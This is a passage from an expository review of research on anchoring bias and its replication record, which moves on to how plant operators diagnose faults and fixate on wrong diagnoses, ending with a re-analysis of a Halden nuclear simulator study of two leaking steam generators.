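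| Feature of the task | Meta-analysis of earlier studies | New metastudy |
|---|---|---|
| More extreme anchors | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Cognitive load (a second task that occupies the mind) | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Greater knowledge of the subject | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Debiasing (a measure meant to counteract the anchor) | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Anchor less relevant to the quantity | Smaller effect or none | Smaller effect |
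| Payment for accuracy | Smaller effect or none | Little or no difference |
| Anchor that indicates the direction of the answer | Smaller effect or none | Little or no difference |

An anchor is less relevant if, for example, it is a length and the question is about a weight.

The two sources disagree about how payment affects anchoring. The metastudy is better evidence here because the researchers decided who could earn money, and its result agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's. If payment does little to reduce anchoring, people can't be giving anchored answers merely because they don't care about being right. But a small payment in an online experiment is a weak incentive, and the result may not apply to an engineer whose estimate could shut down a plant.

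Even absurd anchors can influence estimates. Orr and Guthrie open *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* by asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco is higher or lower than 558 degrees. The question comes from George Quattrone and colleagues, who found that such numbers influenced estimates as much as plausible ones did. An extreme anchor can move estimates further and still have a low anchoring index. If raising the anchor by 450 degrees raises the average estimate by 9 degrees, the index is only 0.02.

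*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports an experiment in which researchers woke people during the night and gave them eight tasks with anchors. The participants showed anchoring on seven of them, but not on the one about the distance from Lisbon to Moscow. Being half asleep did not make the effect larger than usual, so the finding that cognitive load from a second task increases anchoring may not extend to every condition that makes thinking harder.

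Anchoring may also depend on how people answer. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) found no anchoring in two studies where participants used a visual scale or made a forced choice instead of writing down a number.

### Numbers in the background

In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that numbers could influence people who had no reason to think about them. For example, people were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Psychologists call such numbers incidental anchors. If incidental anchors worked reliably, the many numbers on a control room's displays and labels would make it difficult to estimate anything there.

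Replications have not supported the claim that incidental numbers affect estimates. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated one of the original studies, which tested the claim on estimates of sales. According to *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, the new effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original.

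Shanks and colleagues (2020, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*) used the original method in three studies of price estimates and found no significant effect of incidental anchors. They did find strong anchoring with the standard procedure, so unusual participants or careless work probably don't explain the null result. They concluded that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the number. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (Replication Index, 2021) re-analyzed earlier studies and found signs that publication bias had exaggerated the effect of incidental anchors.

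An operator who has only read "500" in an unrelated work order is therefore unlikely to anchor on it when estimating a leak in litres. The risk is greater if a supervisor asks, "Is it more or less than 500 litres?", because the operator then has to consider 500 as a possible answer.

### Random numbers and prices

Schley and Weingarten also found smaller or null effects for random anchors, even though the most famous demonstration of anchoring used a wheel of fortune. Participants can take an anchor as a hint from the experimenter unless it is visibly random, so some of the overall average effect may come from people treating anchors as information.

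The evidence from experiments on prices is similarly uncertain. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as a bottle of wine and a cordless keyboard at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with higher digits offered considerably more.

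In two later experiments, the anchor came from dice rolled in front of participants, and it had no effect on the prices at which they would sell goods. Seeing the dice may have made it obvious that the number was arbitrary. But these participants were selling and the earlier students were buying, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the dice.

In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up. They write that early studies of anchoring found strong, consistent effects, while later ones found weaker, less consistent effects.

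Researchers have disagreed about when a weaker result counts as a failed replication. In another of the 2003 experiments, participants named the payment they would want for listening to unpleasant sounds, after considering 10 cents, 50 cents or no anchor. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. The payments people wanted were about 29% higher with the high anchor than with the low one, roughly half the original effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that this result was consistent with the original. A small study can miss a real effect by chance, so a statistically insignificant result does not by itself show that the effect is absent.

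Small studies can also produce exaggerated estimates of anchoring. Suppose an anchor raises bids by 10%, and an experiment measures the rise with a standard error of 7 percentage points. By the usual standard, the result is statistically significant only if the measured rise is above about 14%, which happens in about 30% of such experiments. Every significant positive result will overstate the true effect, and these are the results journals are most likely to publish.

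Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that studies of anchoring, including replications, routinely have no more than a 30% chance of detecting the effect. They repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised bids by 31%, and increased the chance of detecting an effect from 46% to 96%. In the repeat, the anchor raised bids by 3.4% (confidence interval −3.4% to 10%).

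This is much stronger evidence against the original finding than an insignificant result alone would be, because the interval excludes 31%. It doesn't exclude a modest effect, such as 5%. The result is also for bids, so it provides little evidence about factual estimates, where large replications have found clear anchoring. The results may differ because people have a better idea of what they would pay for a bottle of wine than of how many babies are born in a day.

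### Whether experts resist anchors

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the quantities they were estimating. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents on a task from the agents' own work. They all visited the same house for sale, received detailed information about it, and estimated its value. The information was identical except for the asking price, which was $65,900 for some agents and $83,900 for others.

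The agents who saw the higher asking price valued the house about $7,400 higher, an anchoring index of 0.41. The index for business students was 0.48. The agents' experience therefore reduced the anchoring only slightly, if at all, although they tended to deny that the asking price had influenced them.

Unlike an arbitrary number, however, an asking price may reflect faults or improvements that the seller knows about and a visitor would miss, so a sensible valuer could give it some weight. The experiment shows that the expert agents' estimates followed the asking price and that they did not recognise how much it affected them, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was a mistake.

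Random anchors generally have weak effects, but *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, describes an exception. In experiments by Birte Englich and colleagues, participants, including professional judges, decided on prison sentences. Their decisions moved towards the sentence a prosecutor demanded, even when they knew that the number was random. This is hard to explain as a response to useful information.

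Bystranowski and colleagues combined the results of 29 legal studies of anchoring, with 8,549 participants in total. Anchors had an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare high anchors with low ones, so it includes the effects of both. Bystranowski and colleagues also found possible publication bias, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect.

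Orr and Guthrie found an average correlation of about 0.5 between anchors and negotiation outcomes. The correlation was smaller among professional negotiators and when other numbers were available, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' estimates of probability but not their choice of treatment. A distorted estimate therefore does not always lead to a bad decision. Asking doctors to account for their judgments did not reduce the anchoring.

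One possible explanation is that people often act on a threshold. In the earlier example of a solvent leak, the operator should shut the line down whenever the probability of a leak is above 2%. An anchor that raises the operator's estimate from 20% to 50% makes the estimate much worse or much better, but the operator should shut the line down either way. An anchor that lowers the estimate from 3% to 1% could lead to a disaster, because the operator would leave the line running. Anchoring does most harm when the estimate is close to the threshold, or when the number is itself the decision, as with a prison sentence or the dose of a drug.

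### Why tests cannot identify who is susceptible

Anchoring has a large average effect, but studies of whether people's susceptibility to it is linked to intelligence, narcissism and other traits have produced contradictory results. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) suspected that the susceptibility scores used in this research were mostly noise.

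One common score compares how far a person moved from the anchor with how far they should have moved:

score = (estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor)

The Rio Grande is about 1,885 miles long. Someone who considers 5,000 miles and then estimates 3,000 has moved 2,000 of the 3,115 miles between the anchor and the true value, which gives a score of 0.64. A score of 0 means the person stayed at the anchor, and 1 means they reached the true value.

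If susceptibility to anchoring were a stable trait, people who stayed close to the anchor on one question would tend to do so on others. Röseler and colleagues tested this in 41 studies with 9,825 participants, using four ways of scoring susceptibility. The average correlation between questions was only 0.13. Of the 146 correlations, 33 were above 0.3, the level they considered desirable.

Such scores can be unreliable even when the average effect is large. Suppose a high anchor raises everyone's estimates by about 20 percentage points, but each answer also varies by about 20 points depending on what the person knows and how they guess. Averaging across 500 people nearly cancels out this variation, so the anchor's effect is clear. One person's answers to a few questions are too few for that, and someone who seems resistant to anchors may just have known one of the answers. If anchors affect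 everyone about equally, there is also little real difference between people to measure. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox, and it occurs with other strong experimental effects too.

Asking more questions ought to help. The reliability of a test with k questions, whose answers have an average correlation of r, is approximately

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The studies that Röseler and colleagues analysed typically had six questions. With an average correlation of 0.126 between questions, a six-question test has a reliability of 0.46. It would need 17 questions to reach 0.7, a common minimum.

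Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, had 17 usable questions, on subjects ranging from the weight of a polar bear to the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of cola. They set each anchor at either 1.8 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.8. Anchors significantly influenced estimates on 14 of the questions, with effects from 0.60 to 1.67 standard deviations. Yet the best of the four susceptibility scores had a reliability of only 0.15, and the other three had negative reliabilities, which Weber and Röseler treated as zero. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 78 participants, but nothing in them suggests that a longer test would work.

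Weber and Röseler also explained anchoring to the participants beforehand and asked them not to let the anchors influence them. This warning didn't eliminate the effect. It may have reduced it, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

A few earlier tests had looked reliable, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that the tests measured anchoring. If every anchor in a test is too high, anyone who habitually gives high estimates will seem easily anchored. In another kind of task, people make an estimate, see someone else's, and can then revise their own. They behave consistently in this task, but it measures how much they trust advice over their own first answer.

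The low reliability may mean that anchors affect everyone about equally, that a person's susceptibility changes from one moment to the next, or that the tests are too crude to detect a stable difference. Until researchers can tell these explanations apart, a reported link between anchoring and a personality trait deserves little confidence, and a plant has no sound way to select operators who resist anchors.

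## How an anchor changes a judgment

If a supervisor asks whether a tank has leaked more or less than 500 litres, the operator's estimate will probably move towards 500. Psychologists still disagree about why. The operator might start from 500 and adjust too little, remember facts that fit 500, use the scale of litres differently, or take 500 as a hint about the size of the leak. The cause affects which remedy is likely to work. More time may help an operator who adjusts too little, but one who has remembered one-sided facts needs to think of other facts.

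### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later proposed that this happens because people move away from an implausible anchor in steps, check each new value, and stop at the first plausible one.

Suppose the operator considers anything from 100 to 300 litres plausible. The operator comes down to 300 when starting from 500, and goes up to 100 when starting from 0. The estimates differ by 200 litres, an anchoring index of 0.4, although the operator knows the same things in both cases.

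Epley and Gilovich applied this account to anchors that people come up with themselves. For example, Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust downward. If adjusting takes effort, people should adjust less when something impairs their thinking. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less when they had drunk alcohol or had to memorise a string of letters.

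Paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from these self-generated anchors, but usually not from anchors that the experimenter supplied. Some psychologists concluded that supplied anchors work differently. In 2010, however, Joseph Simmons and colleagues found that paying people increased adjustment from both kinds if they knew which direction to adjust.

Later attempts to reproduce Epley and Gilovich's results on mental effort failed, although the metastudy of 1,968 people did find more anchoring under cognitive load. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and colleagues tested another prediction, that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor. They first wrote the theory as a formula. After t seconds, a person has moved

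adjustment = ⌊t / pause⌋ × strength

where strength is the size of each step, pause is the time between steps, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps. The adjustment stops growing once the person has taken all the steps they are going to take. If an operator moves down from 500 litres by 40 litres every two seconds and stops after five steps, they reach 300 after ten seconds. An operator who has to answer after five seconds has taken only two steps and says 420.

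Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 898 people in total.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Anchoring | Stronger with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Strong | No |
| Mark distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | Reversed | No |
| Choose between two counts of a letter | 60 | One second each, or no limit | None found | No |
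| Type answers to three classic anchoring questions | 368 | Seven seconds each, or no limit | Strong | No |

In the river experiment, the anchors were half or twice the true length, and participants knew whether the answer was above or below the anchor. Only the first six rivers counted toward the result, and the other 24 were included to create time pressure. Estimates were 1,629 km higher after high anchors than after low anchors with the time limit, and 1,507 km higher without it. The difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. In the experiment with classic questions, the time limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds without detectably changing the anchoring effect. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

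Röseler and colleagues concluded that there is no evidence that people adjust steadily in one direction, and that psychologists should discard this version of the theory. The river experiment and the one with classic questions are the strongest evidence. In the city experiment, people overshot, so high anchors led to lower estimates, and time pressure cannot strengthen anchoring in a task that produces none. Participants also had to answer in the last two seconds of every interval, so even those with 22 seconds may have felt rushed at the end.

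The theory could still hold if people in a hurry take the same steps faster, or if all the steps take only a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues think such fast adjustment is unlikely, partly because people can describe their steps. In an earlier experiment on price negotiation, participants who reported each step did move away from the anchor in stages. But asking people to report their steps may encourage them to adjust in steps.

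Röseler and colleagues still favour some form of adjustment. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then part of the way back, so extra time would add steps without necessarily taking them further from the anchor. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) offers some support for the idea that adjustment takes effort. Among more reflective participants, those with higher intelligence tended to show less anchoring. This result depends on scores of how susceptible each person is to anchoring, which were fairly reliable in this study but have been unreliable in most others.

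### Selective accessibility

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that an anchor changes which facts come to mind. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates their theory with the question of whether Germany's average annual temperature is higher or lower than 20°C. People test whether it is 20°C by looking for facts that fit, such as memories of hot summer days. When they then estimate the temperature, those memories come to mind more easily than memories of snow. This one-sided set of memories makes the estimate too high, even though each memory may be accurate.

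*Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four studies that support this theory. An earlier paper, *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, reports that an anchor had more influence when the facts people needed for the comparison also applied to the estimate. People also took longer to estimate after an implausible anchor, because they could reject it without remembering anything about the subject and still had to search their memory when asked for the estimate.

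The theory also correctly predicted when anchoring would not occur. In an experiment from *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016), people compared New York's average annual temperature with a very high number. This raised their estimates of the winter temperature but not the summer temperature. People estimating a summer temperature think of hot days anyway, so the high anchor gave them nothing new to think about. If people simply started from the high number and adjusted too little, both estimates should have risen.

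Direct tests of memory have been less favourable to the selective accessibility theory. An experiment in Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000) seemed to show selective recall. People who had compared the average price of a car with a high number were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, did not find the effect in four experiments using this kind of test, and a fifth using another method also failed to show selective accessibility. They also argued that the test's theoretical basis was weak, so their results remove an important piece of support for the theory but do not refute it.

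In another test, Štěpán Bahník asked people to consider an anchor and then name an example from the relevant category. For instance, someone who had just considered the average price of a car might name a particular model. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports that high anchors did not lead people to name examples with higher values, but people who named such examples did tend to give higher estimates. What people remember may therefore affect their estimates even though the anchor does not determine what they remember. Alternatively, someone who already thinks cars are expensive may both name an expensive model and give a high estimate.

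Anchoring is especially hard to explain by selective accessibility when people have little to remember about the subject. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports anchoring when people estimated quantities from what they could see. Knowledge about the subject helps little with that task, so selective accessibility is unlikely to be the only cause of anchoring.

### Scale distortion

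Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor can change the number people give without changing what they believe. Suppose someone estimates the weight of a wolf and then of a giraffe. Compared with a wolf's weight, 1,000 pounds seems like a lot, so the person gives a lower number for the giraffe than they would have without considering the wolf first, even though they imagine an equally heavy animal.

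If this is right, an anchor should affect later estimates on the same scale, even for a different object. Frederick and Mochon found that estimating one animal's weight shifted estimates of another's, but usually only if both estimates used the same units. They also had people compare a price with the cost of either a camera or a GPS device. The price then influenced estimates of a camera's cost about equally in both cases. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this, because facts about a GPS device are of little use for pricing a camera.

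The two theories also make different predictions about comparisons without numbers. *Variations on anchoring* explains that comparing one object with another could produce anchoring under selective accessibility, since people would still look for similarities. Under scale distortion, it should not, because people have not considered a number on the scale. Mochon and Frederick found no effect from such comparisons, as their scale distortion theory predicts.

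However, a distortion of the scale should disappear once people have considered other numbers on it. Bahník tested this with 512 people in Prague in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021). For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, a display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000. Participants said whether the object's height, length or distance in metres was more or less than that number. They made their estimates only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so 12 other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

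The anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were about 234 metres higher with an anchor of 1,000 than with an anchor of 1, which gives an anchoring index of 0.23. Participants' immediately preceding estimates had a much smaller effect, which was inconsistent across objects. If anchoring worked through scale distortion, the most recent number should have had the largest effect.

Bahník accepts that participants might have remembered each anchor and thought of it again while estimating, which could have distorted the scale a second time. He still thinks scale distortion best explains how an estimate for one animal affects the next, but considers that effect very small compared with ordinary anchoring.

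The theory's claim about units has exceptions too. In *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, Adam Harris and Maarten Speekenbrink found that an anchor can affect an estimate on a different scale under certain conditions, contrary to a strict version of scale distortion.

According to numeric priming, a simpler theory, considering a large number just makes other large numbers come to mind. Bahník's experiment also counts against this theory, because participants considered many other numbers before estimating. The failed replications with incidental numbers, such as those in restaurant names, are further evidence against it.

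### Anchors as hints

People may also move their estimates towards an anchor because they think it is informative. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is more or less than 500 usually has a reason for choosing 500. Participants may assume that an experimenter has also chosen the number for a reason, and that it is near the right answer.

Bayes' rule shows how far a hint should move an estimate. Suppose the operator's own estimate of the leak is 300 litres, with a standard error of 200 litres. The operator treats the supervisor's 500 as a rougher estimate, with a standard error of 400 litres. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the weight on the supervisor's number should be

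(1 / 400²) / (1 / 200² + 1 / 400²) = 0.2

and the operator's new estimate should be

(0.8 × 300) + (0.2 × 500) = 340 litres

People anchor even on numbers they know to be random or absurd, so anchors don't work only as hints. The participants in Prague saw a slot machine produce each number and still gave estimates close to it. People also anchored on the suggestion that San Francisco's average temperature might be 558 degrees. Hints probably account for some anchoring, since Schley and Weingarten found weaker or null effects for random anchors.

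People may also take an anchor as a hint, which makes it harder to test for insufficient adjustment. In the experiment with classic questions, Röseler and colleagues presented each anchor as another participant's answer. They acknowledge that people may have treated it as advice and given it the same weight however much time they had.

### Adjustment as a rational use of time

Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argues that insufficient adjustment can be a reasonable compromise between accuracy and speed. In this model, a person has a rough sense of how probable each possible answer is. Starting from the anchor, they repeatedly consider a random change, up or down. If the new value is more probable than the current one, they accept it. If it is less probable, they accept it with probability

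P(new value) / P(current value)

so they accept a value half as probable as the current one half the time. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step tends to remove a similar proportion of the remaining bias, so later steps improve the estimate less than early ones, while every step takes the same amount of time. The best number of steps, t, is the one that minimises

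expected cost of error + γt

where γ is the cost of the time one step takes.

For example, suppose the operator's knowledge points to 300 litres but the operator starts from 500. Each step halves the remaining distance on average, each litre of error costs one unit, and each step costs 20 units. Leaving out the random variation between estimates, the costs are:

| Steps | Estimate (litres) | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
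|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 350 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 325 | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| 4 | 312.5 | 12.5 | 80 | 92.5 |

The operator should stop after three steps, at 325 litres. The estimate is still too close to the anchor, but a fourth step would use 20 units of time and remove only 12.5 units of error. In an emergency, when the time for each step might count as 60 units, the operator should stop after one step, at 400 litres. If the time for each step counted as the usual 20 units but errors mattered four times as much, the operator should take five steps and reach about 306 litres.

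Epley and Gilovich described people as adjusting until they reach the first plausible value. In Lieder's model, people take the number of steps that works well on average. They can also move in either direction, as Röseler and colleagues now suggest people do.

Lieder fitted the model to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions. Its average anchoring index was 0.53, compared with 0.48 in the experiment. This closeness is weak evidence for the model, because Lieder set the step size and the cost of time to match the results. The model also partly predicted which questions would produce more anchoring, with a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and observed indices. This is better evidence, because the same two settings had to work for every question.

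Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the theory in two further experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was larger, and more when the penalty for errors was larger. This happened whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters supplied it. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that the effect may not have been anchoring.

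The results on time pressure are also a problem for this theory, because a deadline should reduce the number of steps. They would fit if people had already taken all the steps they thought worthwhile before the deadline. The theory also has difficulty with the metastudy's finding that paying people for accuracy makes little or no difference, since payment makes errors more costly. Lieder can explain some cases where payment doesn't help, because extra steps help less when people don't know which way to adjust.

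Even if the theory is right, it explains only why people should stop adjusting early, not why they should start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder answers that numbers in everyday questions are usually relevant, so starting from them is normally a good habit. The theory therefore needs the idea of anchors as hints to explain where people begin.

### The link with confirmation bias

If selective accessibility is correct, anchoring is a case of confirmatory hypothesis testing. When the supervisor mentions 500 litres, the operator tests whether the leak was 500 litres by looking for facts that fit that figure. The operator may remember that the floor was very wet but not that the alarm stopped quickly. An operator who suspects a failed pump can make the same mistake by remembering only the signs of pump failure.

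The operator in the pump case already believes the hypothesis, whereas the operator in the leak case is only considering 500 and has no reason to believe it is the answer. Anchoring would then support Koehler's suggestion that temporarily assuming a hypothesis is true can bias how people evaluate it.

In 1999, Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson proposed a similar mechanism, in which an anchor makes people think about the features it shares with the object they are judging and overlook the features that differ. In their experiments, prompting people to think about differences reduced anchoring, while prompting them to think about similarities had no effect, as one would expect if they were already thinking about similarities. However, thinking about differences could also help people who had adjusted too little, by giving them a reason to adjust further from the anchor.

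The link with confirmation bias depends on whether an anchor makes people remember facts that fit it. Harris and colleagues did not find this effect, and neither did Bahník when he asked people for examples. The New York temperature experiment and Chapman and Johnson's results support the effect only indirectly. Confirmatory testing may contribute to anchoring when people know enough about a subject to remember one-sided facts, but the evidence does not show that it is the usual cause.

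*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* describes anchoring, confirmation bias and belief perseverance as results of giving too much weight to what one already believes and too little to new evidence. This explanation does not depend on selective recall. In the pump example, a normal motor current should reduce the probability of pump failure from 75% to 40%. One way to represent underweighting is to use the square root of the likelihood ratio, which reduces the probability only to 59%.

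This theory describes conservative belief revision well, but it is less convincing for irrelevant anchors. Someone who sees a wheel of fortune stop at 65 did not previously believe that African countries made up 65% of the United Nations, so the theory still has to explain why the person treats the number like a prior belief. It also doesn't explain why people choose uninformative tests, because how they weight evidence matters only once they have it.

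*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which people update a belief by considering a series of possible values, stopping early if their mental resources are limited. If they start from their own previous prediction, they tend to repeat it. If they start from a number that someone else has supplied, their new belief stays too close to that number. The same process can therefore produce both anchoring and a reluctance to change one's mind, although the model does not show that people actually use it.

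If anchoring and confirmation bias share a mechanism, people who anchor strongly might also be more prone to confirmation bias. Researchers cannot yet test this properly because most measures of how strongly a person anchors are too unreliable.

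## How operators diagnose faults and why a wrong diagnosis persists

In most experiments on confirmation bias and anchoring, people solved one puzzle at a time and nothing changed while they thought. Operators of a failing plant have to notice the problem, find its cause and keep the process under control while the fault develops. They may also get no clear sign that they have made a mistake.

### From the alarm to the response

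In a review of psychological research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a project team divided operators' mental work into detecting and noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Understanding a fault takes several steps of its own, and a bias can enter at each of them. On the cooling line, where either the pump has failed or the flow sensor is faulty, it could happen like this:

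| Stage | What the operator does | How a bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | Suspects the pump | Never names the sensor as a rival |
| Search | Chooses what to check | Waits for another alarm, which would come either way |
| Interpretation | Sees a normal motor current | Decides that failed pumps often leave the current normal |
| Estimate | Judges how long the equipment can run without cooling | Stays close to a number that a colleague suggested |
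| Action and feedback | Starts a spare pump and watches the flow | Blames the unchanged reading on the spare |

The first hypothesis is usually reasonable. Pumps cause three-quarters of the low-flow alarms on this line, so the operator is right to suspect the pump. But an operator who never considers another cause can't judge whether later readings fit it better.

The operator's response also tests the diagnosis. Suppose the operator starts the spare pump and the flow reading stays low. If the original pump had failed, the spare would have restored the reading 95% of the time. If the sensor is stuck, the reading will stay low whatever the operator does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.05, and the odds of pump failure fall from 3:1 to 0.15:1, a probability of 13%. To benefit from this evidence, the operator has to wait for the spare to take effect and then resist the idea that the spare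 has failed too.

Sometimes people have to act before they know the cause. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a heart surgery patient whose blood pressure fell dangerously. A physician had opened a valve on an infusion line, letting a drug that lowers blood pressure flow freely into the patient. The team had switched off the infusion device when the pressure fell, and its display showed that it was delivering nothing, so they did not suspect it. An aluminium shield hid the emptying bag, and they noticed the flow only when someone went to hang another bag on the same stand.

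The team believed that "off" meant "not delivering", so they had ruled out the real cause. They still chose the right treatment for low blood pressure, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. Woods and colleagues say it is crucial in operating rooms and similar settings to be able to switch from finding a cause to controlling its effects, because this keeps the patient or plant stable until there is time for a diagnosis.

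### Fixation errors

A mistaken first hypothesis can turn into a fixation error. Woods and colleagues use the term when the mistaken judgment or behaviour persists over time and cues that could have prompted a revision are available. The second condition helps to distinguish fixation from ignorance, as when an operator keeps blaming the pump because they never learned that flow sensors can stick.

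In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation. In one, "this and nothing else", people stick to one strategy or goal. They keep repeating an action, such as restarting the same pump, or rechecking the same instrument, even though they often notice that they are getting nowhere.

In the "everything but that" pattern, people consider many explanations but never the right one. They jump from one action to another, so their behaviour looks incoherent. An operator dealing with a faulty sensor might suspect the pump, then its power supply, then a valve and then a clogged filter, but never the sensor. This does not look much like confirmation bias, because the operator gives up each hypothesis readily. Looking for evidence against the current hypothesis would not help much, since the operator is already doing that and needs a different hypothesis.

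In the "everything is OK" pattern, people do not react to signs of trouble, even when there are several. They assume the plant is normal and explain away whatever suggests otherwise. Sometimes they are right, because many systems produce frequent false alarms.

Certain faults make fixation more likely. In what Paul Johnson and colleagues called garden-path problems, the early cues strongly suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and the later cues that suggest the right one are usually weaker. Suppose the first reading favours the pump by 8 to 1, and each of the next four independent readings favours the sensor by 2 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should end up at

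8 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.5 to 1

which makes the sensor twice as likely as the pump. But none of the four later readings is strong enough to overturn the first one alone. An operator who considers each of them separately, and finds a small excuse for each, will never notice that together they outweigh it.

Operators can also revise a diagnosis too readily. Woods and colleagues point out that an operator whose attention shifts with every new signal may never form a coherent picture of the plant, a problem Dietrich Dörner called "thematic vagabonding". They also note that an operator whose attention stays fixed may miss the signal that matters. When Woods and colleagues wrote, researchers had hardly studied how people balance these risks.

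They also warn against judging fixation with hindsight. An investigator who knows the sensor was faulty can easily pick out the reading that should have alerted the operator. The operator had to pick it out from all the other readings on the panel, without knowing which would matter.

### Cognitive lockup

An operator can also diagnose one fault correctly and miss another. Cognitive lockup is the neglect of a second fault while handling the first. The term is associated with a 1989 study by Neville Moray and I. Rotenberg, who recorded the eye movements and actions of people managing faults in a simulated process plant. People tended to deal with the faults one after the other, which delayed their response to the second.

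Woods and colleagues use "cognitive lockup" as another name for fixation, but the narrower meaning is useful because the two problems can occur separately. If the pump really has failed, an operator who concentrates on it is right about the fault but may have no attention left for a tank that has begun to leak elsewhere. Dealing with one fault at a time is sensible when the first is more urgent, but it becomes dangerous if the operator never checks whether that is still true.

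A 1993 study by Ute Fischer, Judith Orasanu and a colleague, which Woods and colleagues summarise, compared how flight crews handled several interacting problems in a simulator. The more effective crews kept track of how the problems affected one another. The less effective crews simplified the situation, did not prepare for what would come next, and were more likely to run out of time. Each problem had a written procedure, so the difficulty was in managing the problems together.

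A second fault is especially hard to find when the first one could have caused the same symptoms. The operator may then see the evidence, think about it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Two leaking steam generators

Researchers at Halden in Norway created this situation in a nuclear control room simulator in 2014. Five crews of licensed operators each handled two emergencies at a simulated pressurised water reactor that was similar, but not identical, to the ones they worked at. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) later re-analysed the recordings for signs of bias in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*.

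In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through tubes inside steam generators and boils clean water outside the tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive water gets into the steam, and opening that generator's relief valve releases the contaminated steam into the atmosphere. The crew therefore has to isolate the damaged generator and cool the reactor using the others.

The simulated plant had three steam generators. Soon after the first scenario began, an explosion at a nearby construction site shook the control room. After 12 minutes a tube in generator 2 developed a small leak, and after 20 minutes a tube in generator 3 also began to leak. The second leak grew at 25 minutes and again at 40, when it became equivalent to a complete rupture. The crews were supposed to isolate both generators.

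Three of the five crews proceeded as if only one generator was leaking at any given time. They could plausibly attribute the radiation at generator 2 to the much larger rupture in generator 3, because a large leak can raise the radiation readings of nearby equipment, an effect operators call "shine". The pressure in generator 2 also stayed stable for long periods, as it would in a sound generator.

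Shine is common, so the crews were right to consider it, but they were wrong to treat a reading that fitted one leak as evidence against a second. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 20% chance that generator 2 is also leaking. With a rupture nearby, generator 2's monitor would read high 95% of the time if that generator was leaking and 80% of the time if it was not. A high reading therefore raises the probability of a leak only to 23%, which leaves the question open. A water sample from generator 2 could settle it. If samples are contaminated 95% of the time when there is a leak and 5% of the time when there isn't, a contaminated sample raises the probability from 23% to 85%, and a clean one lowers it to under 2%.

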